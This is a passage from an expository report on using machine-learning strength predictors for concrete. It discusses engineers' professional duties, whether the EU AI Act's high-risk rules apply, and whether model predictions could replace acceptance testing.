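American practice divides responsibility between the producer and the designer. NRMCA recommends that the engineer of record, who is responsible for the overall structural design, or a qualified delegate review the mix submission. The designer is also responsible for putting the code's requirements into the project documents. The producer bears the risk of an unsuitable mix, because the acceptance tests ultimately govern. For concretes specified by performance, NRMCA considers a certificate signed by a professional engineer sufficient if it comes with test records and other performance data,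 so the producer can keep the recipe confidential.

A producer could therefore design a mix with a proprietary model without disclosing the model, and the tests would protect the client. If an engineer used the model's output as a design value and nobody tested it, the engineer's signature would be the main protection. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) code of ethics forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents that were not prepared under their direction and control. Engineers still have that duty when they buy the software from a reputable company.

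NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these principles to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer had used AI-assisted drafting software for design documents and given them only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board did not consider using the software unethical in itself, but it found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, meaning real control over the technical decisions. The American Society of Civil Engineers similarly says in policy statement 573 that AI can't be accountable or replace an engineer's professional judgement.

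These principles are harder to apply to a strength prediction than to a drawing. A careful reviewer can see that a drawing has no guardrail, but a prediction of 38 MPa looks the same whether it is right or 10 MPa too high. The reviewer therefore has to check how the model's test data differed from its training data, whether this mix lies within its applicability domain, and how large its overestimates of strength were. An engineer who can't get that information from the supplier has little basis for signing.

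### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, and it is unclear whether either ever applies to a material-property predictor.

The first route covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, where those laws require an independent conformity assessment. As adopted in 2024, the annex includes the laws on machinery, lifts and pressure equipment but not the regulation on construction products. A predictor therefore doesn't fall under this route just because it predicts the behaviour of concrete or asphalt.

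The second route is a list of uses in Annex III. It includes safety components "in the management and operation" of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which a wrong strength prediction for a bridge could do. But the Annex refers to management and operation, and using a model to design a bridge is neither. The Act's introductory recitals support this reading, with examples such as water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in data centres.

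Some uses are harder to classify. For example, a road authority might repair a lane with fast-setting concrete and let software reopen it to traffic as soon as the predicted strength reaches 20 MPa. The prediction would then control part of the road's operation, and an error could put vehicles on concrete that is too weak. It is unclear under the Act whether such software is a safety component in the management of road traffic. The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for an assessment. This exemption might cover a model that only suggests which repairs to test.

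The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, which gives developers more time to find out whether their predictors are high-risk. Even a predictor outside the high-risk category remains subject to the building codes and to the engineer's professional duties.

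### The dispute over replacing tests

Supporters of reduced testing reasonably complain that 28-day results come late and cover only a small share of the trucks. Poor testing also wastes cement. For concrete averaging 35 MPa, the coefficients of variation of 6% and 13% that Mahjoubi and colleagues found in different laboratories correspond to standard deviations of 2.1 and 4.6 MPa. Under the ACI formulas, a 30 MPa concrete would then need an average strength of 32.8 MPa with the lower standard deviation and 37.2 MPa with the higher one. Part of that 4.4 MPa difference may come from scatter in the testing rather than in the concrete.

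Approval can also delay low-carbon mixes, which often have no production record. *ACI Announces 2025 Edition of ACI 318* reports that the American code no longer sets maximum limits on cement substitutes, because it dropped the exposure class that carried them. Producers are therefore freer to propose unfamiliar binders, and a model that finds a good one in two rounds of trials instead of ten could save months. The study of prolonged mixing mentioned earlier goes furthest, suggesting that a standard could drop traditional testing.

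Those who want acceptance to remain based on tests can still accept any use of models before the concrete is delivered. They object that a model can't replace the test that catches faults nobody recorded. Better testing would also reduce the wasted cement while keeping that protection. The case for speed is strongest for new binders, but there is also the least evidence that models predict their behaviour accurately.

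The two sides disagree about whether accurate predictions for past concrete can justify skipping tests on newly delivered concrete. A high R² can't settle this because it mostly reflects ordinary batches, while acceptance depends on detecting bad ones. The relevant figure is the share of bad batches that the model would have identified.

Measuring that share takes a large trial. A model would have to catch 29 out of 29 bad batches before investigators could say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them. Under the ACI formulas, a plant that just meets its required average strength has about 1% of its results more than 3.5 MPa below f′c, so it would need to test about 2,900 batches to expect 29 such results, recording the model's predictions before each test. Some of these low results would come from testing errors, which no model of the concrete could predict, so investigators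 would have to separate them from genuine faults. The model must also raise few enough false alarms that the plant doesn't end up testing every batch anyway.

Large producers and infrastructure projects, such as the one Islam and colleagues studied, have enough concrete for such a trial. But even a perfect score would cover only the kinds of fault that occurred during the trial, and a supporter of testing could fairly ask how a new kind would be detected.
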